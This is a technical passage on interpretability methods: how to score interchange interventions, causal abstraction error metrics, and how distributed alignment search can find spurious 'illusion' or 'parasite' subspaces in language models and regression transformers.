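Some of the network's error may be the same before and after the exchange. Suppose a network always outputs 0.1 too much, giving 3.1 instead of 3.0 before the exchange and 1.85 instead of 1.75 after it. Both outputs are wrong, but the change of −1.25 is correct. Comparing the predicted change with the true change cancels such shared errors, and *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) uses this comparison to score networks that simulate physical systems.

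Subtracting helps only if the errors before and after the exchange are sufficiently correlated. If both errors have variance σ² and their correlation is r, the error in the change has variance 2σ²(1 − r). This is less than σ² only when r is above one half, and it is 2σ² when the errors are uncorrelated.

### Vector outputs

Some networks output a vector, like the transformer of Huang and colleagues that writes out the weights themselves. The normalised score still works if squared distances replace squared differences, but it mixes two kinds of error. For vectors u and v at an angle θ,

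‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cos θ).

The first term is the error in length and the second is the error in direction. Let v be the predicted change c − b and u the actual change p − b. If v is (3, 4) and u is (1.5, 2), the direction is right and the whole squared error of 6.25 comes from the length. If u is instead (5, 0), the length is right and the whole squared error of 20 comes from the direction. Errors in length suggest a wrong step size or a subspace that captures only part of the variable, while errors in direction are consistent with a wrong preconditioner.

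The comparison should use changes from the base output rather than the outputs themselves. If the base output is (10, 0) and the counterfactual output is (10, 1), the cosine between them is 0.995, so an exchange with no effect appears to get the direction almost exactly right, even though the change it produces has zero length and no direction. The cosine should also be reported with the length of the change, because an exchange that moves every output only a tenth of the way to its counterfactual value has a cosine of 1.

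### Approximate abstraction

The theory behind these scores starts with exact abstraction. A high-level model is an abstraction of a detailed system if intervening on the system and then translating the outcome into high-level variables always gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the model. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) relaxes this requirement because useful scientific models rarely meet it. Its examples include the ideal gas law, which is slightly wrong about real gases, and a model of the El Niño climate pattern that reduces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to two variables and predicts only roughly what happens.

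Beckers and his co-authors measure the mismatch by its maximum over interventions. Geiger and colleagues let the experimenter choose the distance, the distribution over interventions, and the statistic that summarises the distances, so the maximum is one option among many. IIA counts exact matches and takes the mean. Taking the mean of squared distances instead gives the mean squared error.

Their example shows how much the choice matters. One model adds whole numbers, and a coarser one uses only multiples of ten. The comparison rounds everything down to the nearest ten. For 17 + 25, the coarse model computes 10 + 20 = 30, while the true sum of 42 rounds to 40. The coarse model is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, and is otherwise exact. This error occurs for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5, the maximum is 10, and the share of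 exact matches is 55 per cent.

The maximum error is awkward to use for regression. Beckers and colleagues assume for simplicity that every variable has finitely many values, so a maximum always exists. With normally distributed weights and inputs, the predicted changes are unbounded, so even an exchange that moves every output 99 per cent of the way to its predicted value has unbounded errors. The largest error in an experiment then depends mostly on how many pairs the experimenter drew, so a maximum is informative only over a stated range of prompts.

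The mean has the opposite problem. If the error is 0.01 on 99 pairs and 10 on the last one, the mean squared error is 1.0, which is far from the squared error of any pair. Reporting the median and the 99th percentile as well makes such cases visible. How much rare failures matter depends on the purpose. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs, while others matter less.

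*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) combines the two approaches by averaging the error over interventions and taking the worst case over a set of input distributions close to the observed one. This is easy to approximate in regression by computing the average error separately for several kinds of prompt, such as those with larger weights or correlated inputs, and reporting the worst average.

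### Testing the scores on systems with known answers

Many scores are possible, so we need a way to check whether a given score accepts true hypotheses and rejects false ones. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, built from ten simulated systems. They include gas particles described by the ideal gas law, individual predators and prey described by population equations, diffusing particles described by the heat equation, and the transistors of the MOS 6502 processor described by its instructions. Another is a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a short sorting program. For each system, the researchers wrote the translation into high-level variables by hand and made deliberately false versions of the explanation or the system.

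They then evaluated more than thirty metrics. Some compare only outputs, some compare responses to input changes, some measure the information in internal states, and some use interventions. They wanted the normalised error to be at most 0.10 for valid explanations and at least 0.15 for invalid ones. Only metrics based on interventions separated the two reliably.

Fixed thresholds like these depend heavily on the normalisation. The benchmark converts R-squared into an error of (1 − R²)/2. On that scale, the intervention with no effect and an R-squared of 0.94 would have an error of 0.03 and count as valid. (Méloux and colleagues use R-squared only for interventions on inputs, so this particular mistake doesn't arise there.)

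Their own metric is the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). One version works as follows:

1. Choose some high-level variables at random and set them to random values from their ranges.
2. Find a low-level state that translates into those values, and set the system to it.
3. Run both models, translate the system's result into high-level variables, and measure the distance between the two results.
4. Repeat, and average the distances.

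Another version starts from a random low-level intervention and translates it into a high-level one. Unlike IIA, the CAE can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it needs no source run. But the experimenter must be able to compute a state for any chosen value, and a rotation learned from exchanges isn't enough to do that. In a regression transformer, the CAE would therefore need a fitted formula for the state, which would bring the difficulties of computed values.

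The CAE also tests the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Omitting them implies that they have no influence on the result, so Méloux and colleagues overwrite them with random noise in some of the samples, while keeping the high-level model unchanged. Any effect this has on the result adds to the error.

#### Six false explanations

Six small constructed cases test which mistakes each metric can detect. In each, a false explanation matches ordinary behaviour or fails only under particular interventions.

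- **Hidden confounder.** A resource that the explanation omits changes the final number of prey.
- **Backup path.** The explanation is that X determines M and M determines Y. In the system, Y is also true whenever exactly one of two omitted variables is true.
- **Wrong intermediate variable.** The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The explanation has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3, which gives the same z.
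- **Spurious mediator.** The system computes m and y separately from x, but the explanation derives y from m.
- **Unreachable states.** M could be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but only 0 and 2 ever occur. The explanation is wrong only about M = 1.
- **Wrong causal direction.** The system derives y from m, but the explanation derives both separately from x.

The CAE detected all six, but without the noise test it missed the hidden confounder and the backup path. IIA detected only the spurious mediator and the unreachable states.

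These misses are not equally serious failures of IIA. The hidden confounder and the backup path are real gaps, since exchanging m never disturbs the omitted parts. The wrong intermediate variable is less serious because the two descriptions differ only in the scale of m, so exchanging m gives the same z under both. The CAE still registers an error because its hand-written translation fixes the scale in advance.

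The other two results are puzzling. Exchanging m should easily reveal the wrong causal direction, because y changes in the system when the explanation predicts no change. Copying states from ordinary runs should never produce M = 1, so IIA had no obvious way to detect the unreachable states. Both results probably depend on how the benchmark implements IIA, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from them about exchanges in general.

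The noise test is worth adding to an interchange experiment, but the experimenter has to decide what is irrelevant under the hypothesis. The part of the state outside the learned subspace usually isn't irrelevant, because it may hold the base run's inputs or query. An attention head with no role in the hypothesised algorithm is a better target. Random noise can also push a network into states it never normally produces. This sometimes happened in the case with unreachable states, and it raised the error of the valid explanation. Replacing the irrelevant part with its value from another run is less likely to do so.

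#### How many interventions are enough

For most systems, 30 sampled interventions were enough to distinguish the valid explanation from the invalid one nearly every time. The gas needed more because its measurements vary more between runs.

Thirty interventions may not always be enough. Méloux and colleagues computed each score 100 times for a valid explanation and 100 times for an invalid one, then tested whether the two sets differed. An experimenter with one hypothesis about a trained network has no valid explanation to compare it with. Thirty interventions are also likely to miss rare errors. In an experiment on sorting transformers of different sizes, the number of interventions needed for 95 per cent detection was inversely proportional to the error's frequency and didn't depend on the size of the network. An error that affects one pair in a hundred has only a 26 per cent chance of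 appearing among 30 random pairs, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 pairs.

The gas simulation is the best evidence that such a score works for real-valued variables. At low density, the ideal gas law had a CAE of 0.02 for predicting pressure from volume and temperature. As the density increased and the law became less accurate, the CAE rose steadily and approached 1. Changing the temperature exponent from 1 to 0.5 raised the CAE to about 0.7, while changing it to 1.5 raised the CAE to about 0.42. The score therefore reflects how wrong an equation is, but lowering the exponent increased it more than raising the exponent by the same amount.

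The benchmark's main limitation for our purposes is that the researchers supplied every translation by hand. In a trained network, the experimenter has to learn the alignment map. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the CAE doesn't prevent the map from being so complicated that a false explanation passes. Most of the ten systems also have no omitted parts, so the evidence for the noise test comes mainly from the small constructed cases.

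### What one average hides

Suppose half the pairs have a squared gap of 1 between b and c, and the exchange closes it. The other half have a squared gap of 0.01, and the exchange leaves it unchanged. The normalised score is 1 − 0.005/0.505 = 0.99, although the hypothesis fails on half the pairs. Scoring the pairs separately by the size of the predicted change reveals the failure, but we have to know to split them that way.

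Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, split the inputs according to which exchanges succeed. They take inputs that the network answers correctly and try the exchange on every pair in both directions. They then draw a graph with inputs as points, joining two inputs with a line if both exchanges succeed, and search for large groups in which at least 98 per cent of the possible lines are present. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. The classifier is essential because a group chosen for its successes will have a high success rate by construction.

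In their first test, GPT-2 small learned to compute "(A and B) or C" from strings of tokens. One site appeared to carry the final answer, with an IIA of 0.78. The method split the inputs into two groups, with high IIA within each group and low IIA between them. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer was C. The site carried C, so it appeared to carry the answer wherever the two were equal. By repeating the procedure, Li and colleagues found the other intermediate variables and eventually the full formula.

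A second test gave a language model ten sentences about people filling containers, followed by a question about who filled a particular one. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by the position of the sentence. Only 24 per cent of pairs were interchangeable. The hypothesis worked well for questions about the first three sentences or the last, and poorly for those in the middle. A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90 per cent, and one that used the model's internal features reached 98 per cent.

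In the third test, Li and colleagues learned a subspace that was supposed to carry the language spoken in a city. Its IIA was only 14.3 per cent overall, but about 98 per cent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. But exchanging the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an exchange with no effect would also succeed. Success within these groups is therefore little evidence that the subspace carries the language. The intervention with an R-squared of 0.94 had the same problem, although the answers in this task are discrete.

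To apply the method to regression, the experimenter could join two prompts when the errors in both directions are within the noise floor. Pairs whose predicted change is also within the noise floor could be left out, because otherwise the groups may collect prompts for which the exchange should do nothing. Li and colleagues tested mostly hypotheses with a single variable, and they warn that with several interacting variables the approximation errors may add up until no large group remains. A simpler option is to plot the error against properties of the prompts. For gradient descent, the experimenter could use the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, since gradient descent and Newton's method differ most on prompts where this ratio is high.

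## Subspaces that pass the test without carrying the variable

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps whatever subspace gives the predicted outputs. Often the network does use that subspace to carry the variable. But the search can also combine two unrelated directions, one that follows the variable and one that affects the output. Exchanging this combination changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, often on new prompts too, even though the network doesn't use it to carry the variable. Unrestricted maps make this trivially easy, but it also happens with linear maps and rotations.

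### An unused direction joined to a silent one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a small network to explain one way a subspace can pass the test without carrying the variable. The network's input is a real number x, and its three hidden units (h1, h2, h3) hold (x, 0, x). Its output is h3 + 2h2, which equals x because h2 is always zero.

With base input 1 and source input 2, the two states differ by (1, 0, 1). Exchanging h3 raises the output from 1 to 2, as it should. Exchanging the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead has the same effect. The difference between the states has a component of 1/√2 along this direction, so the exchange adds (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the base state, which gives (1.5, 0.5, 1) and an output of 1 + 2·0.5 = 2. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so the squared error is zero and the normalised score is 1, as for h3.

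Neither h1 nor h2 could do this alone. The value of h1 varies with the input, but nothing later depends on it. The output depends on h2, but h2 is zero in both runs, so copying it changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected and h2 dormant. When the experimenter exchanges a mixture of the two, the difference in h1 between the runs determines how far h2 moves.

A rotation limits how strong this effect can be. If the exchanged direction is at an angle α to h1, then h2 moves by cos α sin α times the difference in h1. Makelov and colleagues prove that this factor is largest at 45 degrees, where it is one half. To change the output by the right amount in this network, the weight on h2 therefore has to be at least twice the weight on h3. If it were four times the weight on h3, the output would change by the right amount at 15 and 75 degrees and by twice that at 45. A search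 that minimises squared error would settle on 15 or 75 degrees, while one that minimises cross-entropy would favour the larger change at 45.

### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-completion task used in the Pythia experiments. The right answer is whichever of the two names appears only once. Earlier research had found that a few attention heads write the order of the names into the residual stream at the last token, and that later heads use this order to pick a name.

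Between these heads is an MLP layer, which processes each token separately and seemed to contribute little to the task. Its output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for name order in these hidden units and another in the residual stream. They measured the percentage by which each exchange reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent makes the two names equally likely, and 200 per cent fully reverses the log-odds.

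| What they exchanged | MLP hidden units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its unused part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero eliminated most of the effect. In the residual stream, removing the part that does not affect three of the later heads hardly changed the effect.

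Prompts with the two name orders were much further apart along the discarded part of the MLP direction than along the part that affects the output. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest push.

The test prompts used new names, places and sentence templates, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones of a similar size when computing the effect of the exchange. DAS then found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one, even though random weights can't have learned to carry name order.

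Makelov and colleagues expect directions that pass the test without carrying the variable to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. This is because the hidden activations usually still differ between the two kinds of input, and the output matrix can produce almost any change in the residual stream. A regression transformer with MLP layers between its attention layers meets the same conditions, so an experimenter could easily seem to find the regression residual in a layer that plays no part in computing it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can't bypass it at that token.

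### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, object to calling these directions illusions. They apply the removal check to h3, the unit that obviously carries x in the small network. The output depends on the state only through the combination h3 + 2h2. The part of the h3 direction that lies along this combination is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and exchanging that part keeps only 20 per cent of the effect. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, so the check wrongly rejects h3.

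The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 40 per cent, so in this network the supposed illusion does better on the check than h3. Wu and colleagues also say that Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length one, and that this makes the problem worse. I get a different result, because both directions keep their full effect after rescaling. The remaining part of each points in the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5, so the check doesn't single out the supposed illusion with or without rescaling.

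This matters for regression because the output is usually a single number. If a site affects the output only through one linear combination, as the query token's final residual stream often does, removing the unused part and rescaling always gives the same direction. The check is more informative earlier in the network, where many combinations still affect the output.

Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that there is no reason to expect natural variation to avoid directions that later layers ignore, so a good representation can have a large unused part. They also point out that the small network has more than one correct description, and Makelov and colleagues say much the same in an appendix. If we rotate the hidden units so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of them, that unit carries x to the output, and the other two are a disconnected unit and a dormant one. Deleting the rest of the state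 doesn't show which description is right either, because the output is x whether we keep only h3, which leaves (0, 0, x), or only the mixed direction, which leaves (x/2, x/2, 0).

I think this argument works for the small network, where no set of axes is better than another. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP units with the residual stream, and that there is good evidence that different components have different functions.

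The other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. Exchanging the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2 per cent of pairs, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They add that log-odds can mislead. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components in GPT-2 together produce the answer, so one that consistently moves the log-odds this far is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

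Wu and colleagues' own experiments gave an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer. Both sides therefore agree that GPT-2 makes little or no use of this MLP layer to pass on the order of the names. They disagree about whether DAS was misleading or the low IIA was a sufficient warning.

A misleading result is harder to recognise in regression. A shift of 46.7 per cent is nearly a quarter of a full reversal, and an exchange that moved every regression output that far would have a normalised score of about 0.4. An experimenter could mistakenly conclude from this score that the network stores the variable partly at this site and partly elsewhere.

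Makelov and colleagues had also found such directions for facts, such as one that makes a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The reply seems right to me about these, because they learned each direction from a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce one particular answer. The experiment with random weights is much better evidence, and the reply doesn't address it.

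### How often the search takes a hidden route

Liu and Chen also tested whether DAS would use the inactive pathways they planted in four language models. They searched in the residual stream, the site that Makelov and colleagues recommend. On the task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successful exchanges got most of their effect from a planted pathway, as long as that pathway pushed individual units out of their normal range. On a task of choosing between "is" and "are", the figure was at most 7 per cent in GPT-2, whose own signal was stronger, but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. Searching in the residual stream therefore does not guarantee that DAS finds a subspace the model normally uses. No earlier component can bypass the residual stream, but an exchange there can still activate a dormant pathway in a later layer.

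In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in the later layers reduced the share of successes on the gender task that relied mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to less than 5 per cent. The success rate also fell, from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. But when Liu and Chen stopped the search from using the directions that really carried gender, nearly all the remaining successes came from planted pathways even with the penalty.

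In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful exchanges relied heavily on later units outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about pathways that push single units out of range. In the models with planted pathways, the same measure detected at most 2.6 per cent of the false successes in which only the combination of units was unusual.

Liu and Chen ran DAS on an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B with the main directions excluded from the search. It succeeded on 154 "is" or "are" examples, and 49 of those successes relied on units outside their normal range. Liu and Chen call these 49 only candidates for hidden pathways, because later layers may compensate when the test holds units within their range. DAS readily uses hidden pathways when they exist, but we don't know how often they occur in ordinary networks.

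Distance from natural states may not reveal such a pathway. One reason, given by Tanyel and Ayvaz, is that a learned exchange never changes the state by more than the whole difference between the two runs.

### Parasite features

In the GPT-2 experiment, the model did use name order, and DAS was wrong only about where the model represented it. *Parasite Features* describes a more serious error, in which the network doesn't use the hypothesised variable for the task. An alignment map links a direction that separates two kinds of input to an unrelated direction that steers the output. Both directions can be active in ordinary runs. The first may be useful in some other task, so later layers don't necessarily ignore it.

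The paper proves that an invertible linear map can do this for any variable with two values, under three conditions:

- Pushing a state far enough along the steering direction always gives one kind of output, and pushing it far enough the other way always gives the other kind.
- The two classes of input lie on opposite sides of a gap along the separating direction.
- The two directions are not parallel, and states in the same class are close together along the separating direction compared with their distance from the point where the output changes.

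The proof uses the fact that a general linear map can read along one direction and write along another. Let a and s be perpendicular unit vectors in the separating and steering directions. The exchange adds (a·(h_s − h_b))(a + λs) to the base state, and the map can be chosen to give λ any value.

The last condition ensures that a suitable λ exists. Suppose states from different classes are at least 6 apart along a, and states from the same class are at most 1 apart. Their coordinates along s have absolute values between 2 and 3, and the output changes once a state passes 1 or −1. If the classes differ, the exchange must move the state by more than 3 + 1 = 4, so λ must be above 4/6. If the classes match, it must move the state by less than 1, the smallest distance from a state to a threshold, so λ must be below 1. With λ = 0.8, every exchange gives the predicted output.

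A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify the push. The paper's theorem for this case is stricter. In the example, it would require the classes to be more than 8 apart and limit how much states of the same class can vary along s.

#### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1b

To show that this happens in practice, the researchers tested the plainly false hypothesis that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Their prompts resembled "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Both subjects are singular, so a competent model predicts "is" after either prompt.

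They rotated the state of Pythia-1b, a small language model, at the last token of the subject. They then applied a general linear map to two of the rotated coordinates and exchanged one of them. After the map was trained on 400 pairs, the exchange strongly shifted the model toward the verb form predicted by the false hypothesis on held-out pairs. A plain rotation was less effective in Pythia, but it worked as well as the general map in GPT-2 medium. There, exchanging one direction made the falsely predicted verb form about twelve times more likely relative to the other form.

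#### The carry digit in Llama-3.1-8B

The second case is harder to recognise because the hypothesis is reasonable. When a language model adds 27 and 64, it might store whether the last digits produce a carry. If we replace this variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99 per cent of these sums right. The map with two extra linear coordinates found one that passed the test.

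The researchers then trained similar maps for absurd hypotheses in which the carry changes the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every map reached an accuracy of at least 96.6 per cent. The same separation between inputs can seem to add 7 as well as 10, so seeming to add 10 isn't evidence that the model uses it as a carry.

### What removing the subspace shows

If the model relied on the learned plane to carry the digit, deleting that plane should make its arithmetic less accurate. Llama's accuracy was 99.1 per cent with the plane and 98.8 per cent without it. Deleting random planes instead gave an average accuracy of 99.12 per cent over ten trials, with a spread of 0.13.

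The loss of 0.3 percentage points is slightly more than random removal causes, but far less than we would expect if the model stored the carry only in this plane. For random last digits, 45 per cent of sums have a carry, and a model that always assumed there was none would get those sums wrong.

The test should remove the whole plane spanned by h1 and h2, not just the exchanged direction. In the three-unit network, deleting only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x). The output falls to zero, so the direction looks essential, but deleting both h1 and h2 leaves the output at x. A plain rotation gives only the one direction, so the experimenter has to identify the plane's second direction before running this test.

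Removal can also make a variable look unused when the network stores it twice. Suppose two coordinates both hold a residual r, and a later layer uses whichever is larger in size. Deleting either coordinate has no effect, because the other still holds r. But the layer does depend on both, since raising either one from 0.5 to 2 changes the value it uses to 2. Deleting both would show that the layer uses r, but only an experimenter who knows about the second copy would try this. Real networks can also compensate for missing components, so *Parasite Features* treats its result as strong evidence rather than proof.

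The test isn't available for the gender hypothesis, since the model never performs that task and so has no accuracy to lose.

### Mapping the outputs over the plane

The researchers also moved the states of randomly chosen test prompts to points all over the learned plane and mapped how much each output changed. They then marked where the unaltered prompts lie on this map.

In ordinary subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lie in different output regions. Moving a state from one group of prompts to the other changes the verb, so the same direction separates the inputs and steers the output.

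In the maps for gender and the carry digit, by contrast, the two classes of prompts differ along one diagonal, but both lie in a region where the output is constant. The output changes only when the state moves along the other diagonal, where the classes don't differ. The learned exchange moves the state along both diagonals at once, so a difference between inputs becomes a change in output.

The map also suggests a simple test: exchanging both coordinates of the plane at once, which moves the base state to the source's position. If the plane carries the carry digit, the answer should change by 10. If the feature is parasitic, the state only moves from one harmless position to another, and the answer stays the same.

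The map shows only that this plane doesn't store the digit in the way the exchange suggested. The model may still store a carry variable elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

### The regression version

The same construction works for a residual. What follows is a derivation from the two mechanisms, not a published finding.

Take the base run of the two-step example. Its first example has the input x_1 = (1, 0), the target 2 and a prediction of 1 after the first step, so its second-step residual is 1. Replacing this residual with r′ should change the output by

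0.5 (x_1·x_q)(r′ − 1),

where x_q is the base query and 0.5 is the step size. Now suppose that a trained network also keeps the original target in a direction that later layers ignore. Another direction shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the query. A general linear map can read the first and write to the second, with a scale that makes the exchange change the output by 0.5(y′ − 2), where y′ is the source's target.

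| Source target | Source prediction | Source residual | Base query | Predicted change | Spurious change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | (1, 2) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | (−1, 2) | 1.25 | −1.25 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 | (0, 2) | 0 | −1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | −1.5 | (1, 2) | −1.25 | 0 |

(All these sources are possible. Their second example has the input (1, 1) and a target of 2.5, 1 or 5.)

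We can't tell from the pair in the top row whether the subspace carries the residual, and more held-out pairs like it wouldn't help. The next two rows change the base query. The spurious exchange always pushes the prediction the same way, whereas a residual's effect depends on x_1·x_q and can vanish or change sign. The last two rows separate the residual from the target. Sources with a different target but the same residual should leave the output unchanged, and sources with the same target but a different residual should change it.

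This separation is impossible if every prompt has the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each second-step residual is then half its target, no matter how much the targets vary.

#### How high a spurious subspace can score

Suppose the spurious subspace follows the residual perfectly but ignores the query. If x_1·x_q has mean m and variance v and is independent of the residuals, the best constant push has a normalised score of m²/(m² + v) on random pairs. This score is 0.92 when x_1·x_q is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5, and 0 when x_1·x_q has a mean of zero. Varying the queries within a narrow range therefore isn't enough to rule out the spurious subspace.

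Next, suppose the effect of the query is right but the subspace tracks a variable that is only correlated with the residual. If the correlation is ρ, the best normalised score is ρ². A correlation of 0.95 gives a score of 0.90, which could easily be mistaken for that of a correct hypothesis with some error in the network. Drawing more pairs from the same distribution wouldn't lower the score.

Regression is in one respect a stricter test than the tasks in *Parasite Features*. In those tasks, the verb doesn't change until the state crosses a threshold, so small errors in the push don't matter. In regression, the spurious push has to be the right size for every pair. If the steering direction's effect levels off for large movements, the output will change less than predicted on pairs with large predicted changes.

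A gradient is harder to imitate than a single residual, as long as the queries vary, because the spurious subspace would need a steering direction for every component of the gradient. Each direction's effect would also have to be proportional to the matching component of the query.

#### When no pair exposes it

Testing on held-out pairs cannot reveal the error if the steering direction is part of what the network normally uses as the residual. Suppose the three-unit network is inside an example token, so that its units hold (r, 0, r), and the next attention layer uses h3 + 2h2 as the residual. Exchanging the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes this sum from r to the source's residual, which the attention layer multiplies by x_1·x_q as usual. The output is right for every query and every source. But this network does use the residual, so the experimenter is wrong, at most, about which direction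 carries it.

If h1 held the target instead, the exchange would still pass for every query, but the pairs in the last two rows of the table would show that h1 held the target.

An output map can help distinguish these cases from the first one. The experimenter keeps the base prompt fixed, because the correct slope depends on x_1·x_q, and moves the state across the plane of the two directions. They also mark where the states of unaltered prompts lie and what each prompt's residual is. If the plane carries the residual, the output should change along the direction in which the natural residuals vary, at a rate of 0.5(x_1·x_q). In the spurious case from the table, the output is constant along that direction and changes only across it.

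The experimenter can also adapt the absurd carry hypotheses to regression by running the same search with deliberately false predictions, such as three times the correct change or a change that ignores the query. If the learned maps fit these predictions on held-out pairs nearly as well as they fit the correct one, the search is flexible enough to produce the effect by itself.

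## Comparing a learned subspace with copying the whole state

If the search for a subspace can fit false predictions, it can also make a true prediction look stronger than it is. The experimenter can check how much of a learned subspace's effect comes from the search by comparing that effect with that of copying the whole state at the same site. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect depends only on what the network computed at that site and how later layers use it.

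Intervening on a learned subspace can have a larger measured effect than copying the whole state, even though the whole state contains every subspace. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, scores an intervention by how far it shifts the log-odds between two answers, and interprets a larger shift as a larger causal effect at the site. Its published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. DAS also exceeded whole-state patching for name order in GPT-2's residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the source of this excess and measure it in fourteen language models.

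### What the whole state can do

Let T be the total effect, the change in output when the network gets the source input instead of the base input. Let G be the effect of patching the whole state at a site. G is exactly T when every difference between the runs has to pass through the site. This is true of the states of all tokens after any given layer, and of the last layer's state at the last token. After the copy, the rest of the network repeats the source run. If patching a learned subspace at such a site has an effect above T, it moves the output further than the source run does.

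Copying a single token's state in a middle layer leaves information from the base run in the other tokens, so G has to be measured. G is usually smaller than T, but in Pythia-410m, copying the states of two words in a film review moved the output by 121.7 per cent of T. A learned subspace should therefore be compared with G at the same site.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Write Δ for the difference between the source and base states, and w for the gradient of the output with respect to the state. For small changes, moving the state by v changes the output by w·v. Exchanging a unit direction d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

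e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

The separate moves along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to Δ, so their effects add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. The same holds for a full set of perpendicular subspaces. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the effects of the other parts must sum to a negative number, so exchanging the rest would push the output back.

In a two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, the state changes by Δ = (1, 0), along the variable, and the output gradient is w = (1, 1).

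| What is exchanged | Move of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The variable's direction, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Best single direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction perpendicular to the best one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The best direction lies halfway between Δ and w. Patching along it raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same in both runs, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by the same amount. The direction that isolates the variable has an effect of exactly 1, so the best direction's larger effect doesn't mean that it isolates the variable more cleanly.

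If the angle between w and Δ is θ, copying along the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of copying the whole state. This factor is 1.207 at 45 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, copying the whole state has no effect, but copying along the direction halfway between w and Δ still does, which is how the dormant-pathway illusion arises.

### What the loss rewards

Whether a search ends up at such a direction depends on its loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the source's answer becomes more probable, so minimizing it can push the search beyond G. Tanyel and Ayvaz call losses of this kind effect-seeking. A squared error is target-aimed, meaning it is lowest at a chosen effect. In the example, an effect-seeking loss leads to a direction with an effect of 1.207, while a squared error with a target of 1 leads to a direction with an effect of 1.

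Some methods choose a direction without running the intervention at all, for instance by taking the difference between the average states of two classes. If the excess comes from the loss, these methods should rarely exceed whole-state patching. CausalGym's published scores fit this prediction. DAS exceeds whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods together do so in only 112 of 1,740. (An error in the benchmark's code lowered some of the other methods' scores. With the error corrected, the difference of means rises to about the level of whole-state patching, and DAS still exceeds both.)

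With many pairs, copying along a single direction can also have a smaller average effect than copying the whole state. Suppose Δ and w are both (1, 0) in one pair and both (0, 1) in another. Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 in each pair, but copying along any single direction has an average effect of one half. A search for a vector-valued variable has the same problem if it uses too few coordinates, and changing the loss doesn't help.

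### Ninety tasks at the last state

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks from six published sources, including grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and name completion. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. For each task and model, they trained single directions with different losses from the same three random starting points, then measured the effects on test pairs. They began with the last layer's state at the last token, where patching the whole state gives exactly T.

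| Loss | Median effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model |
| Squared error aimed at T | Within 3.0 per cent of T |
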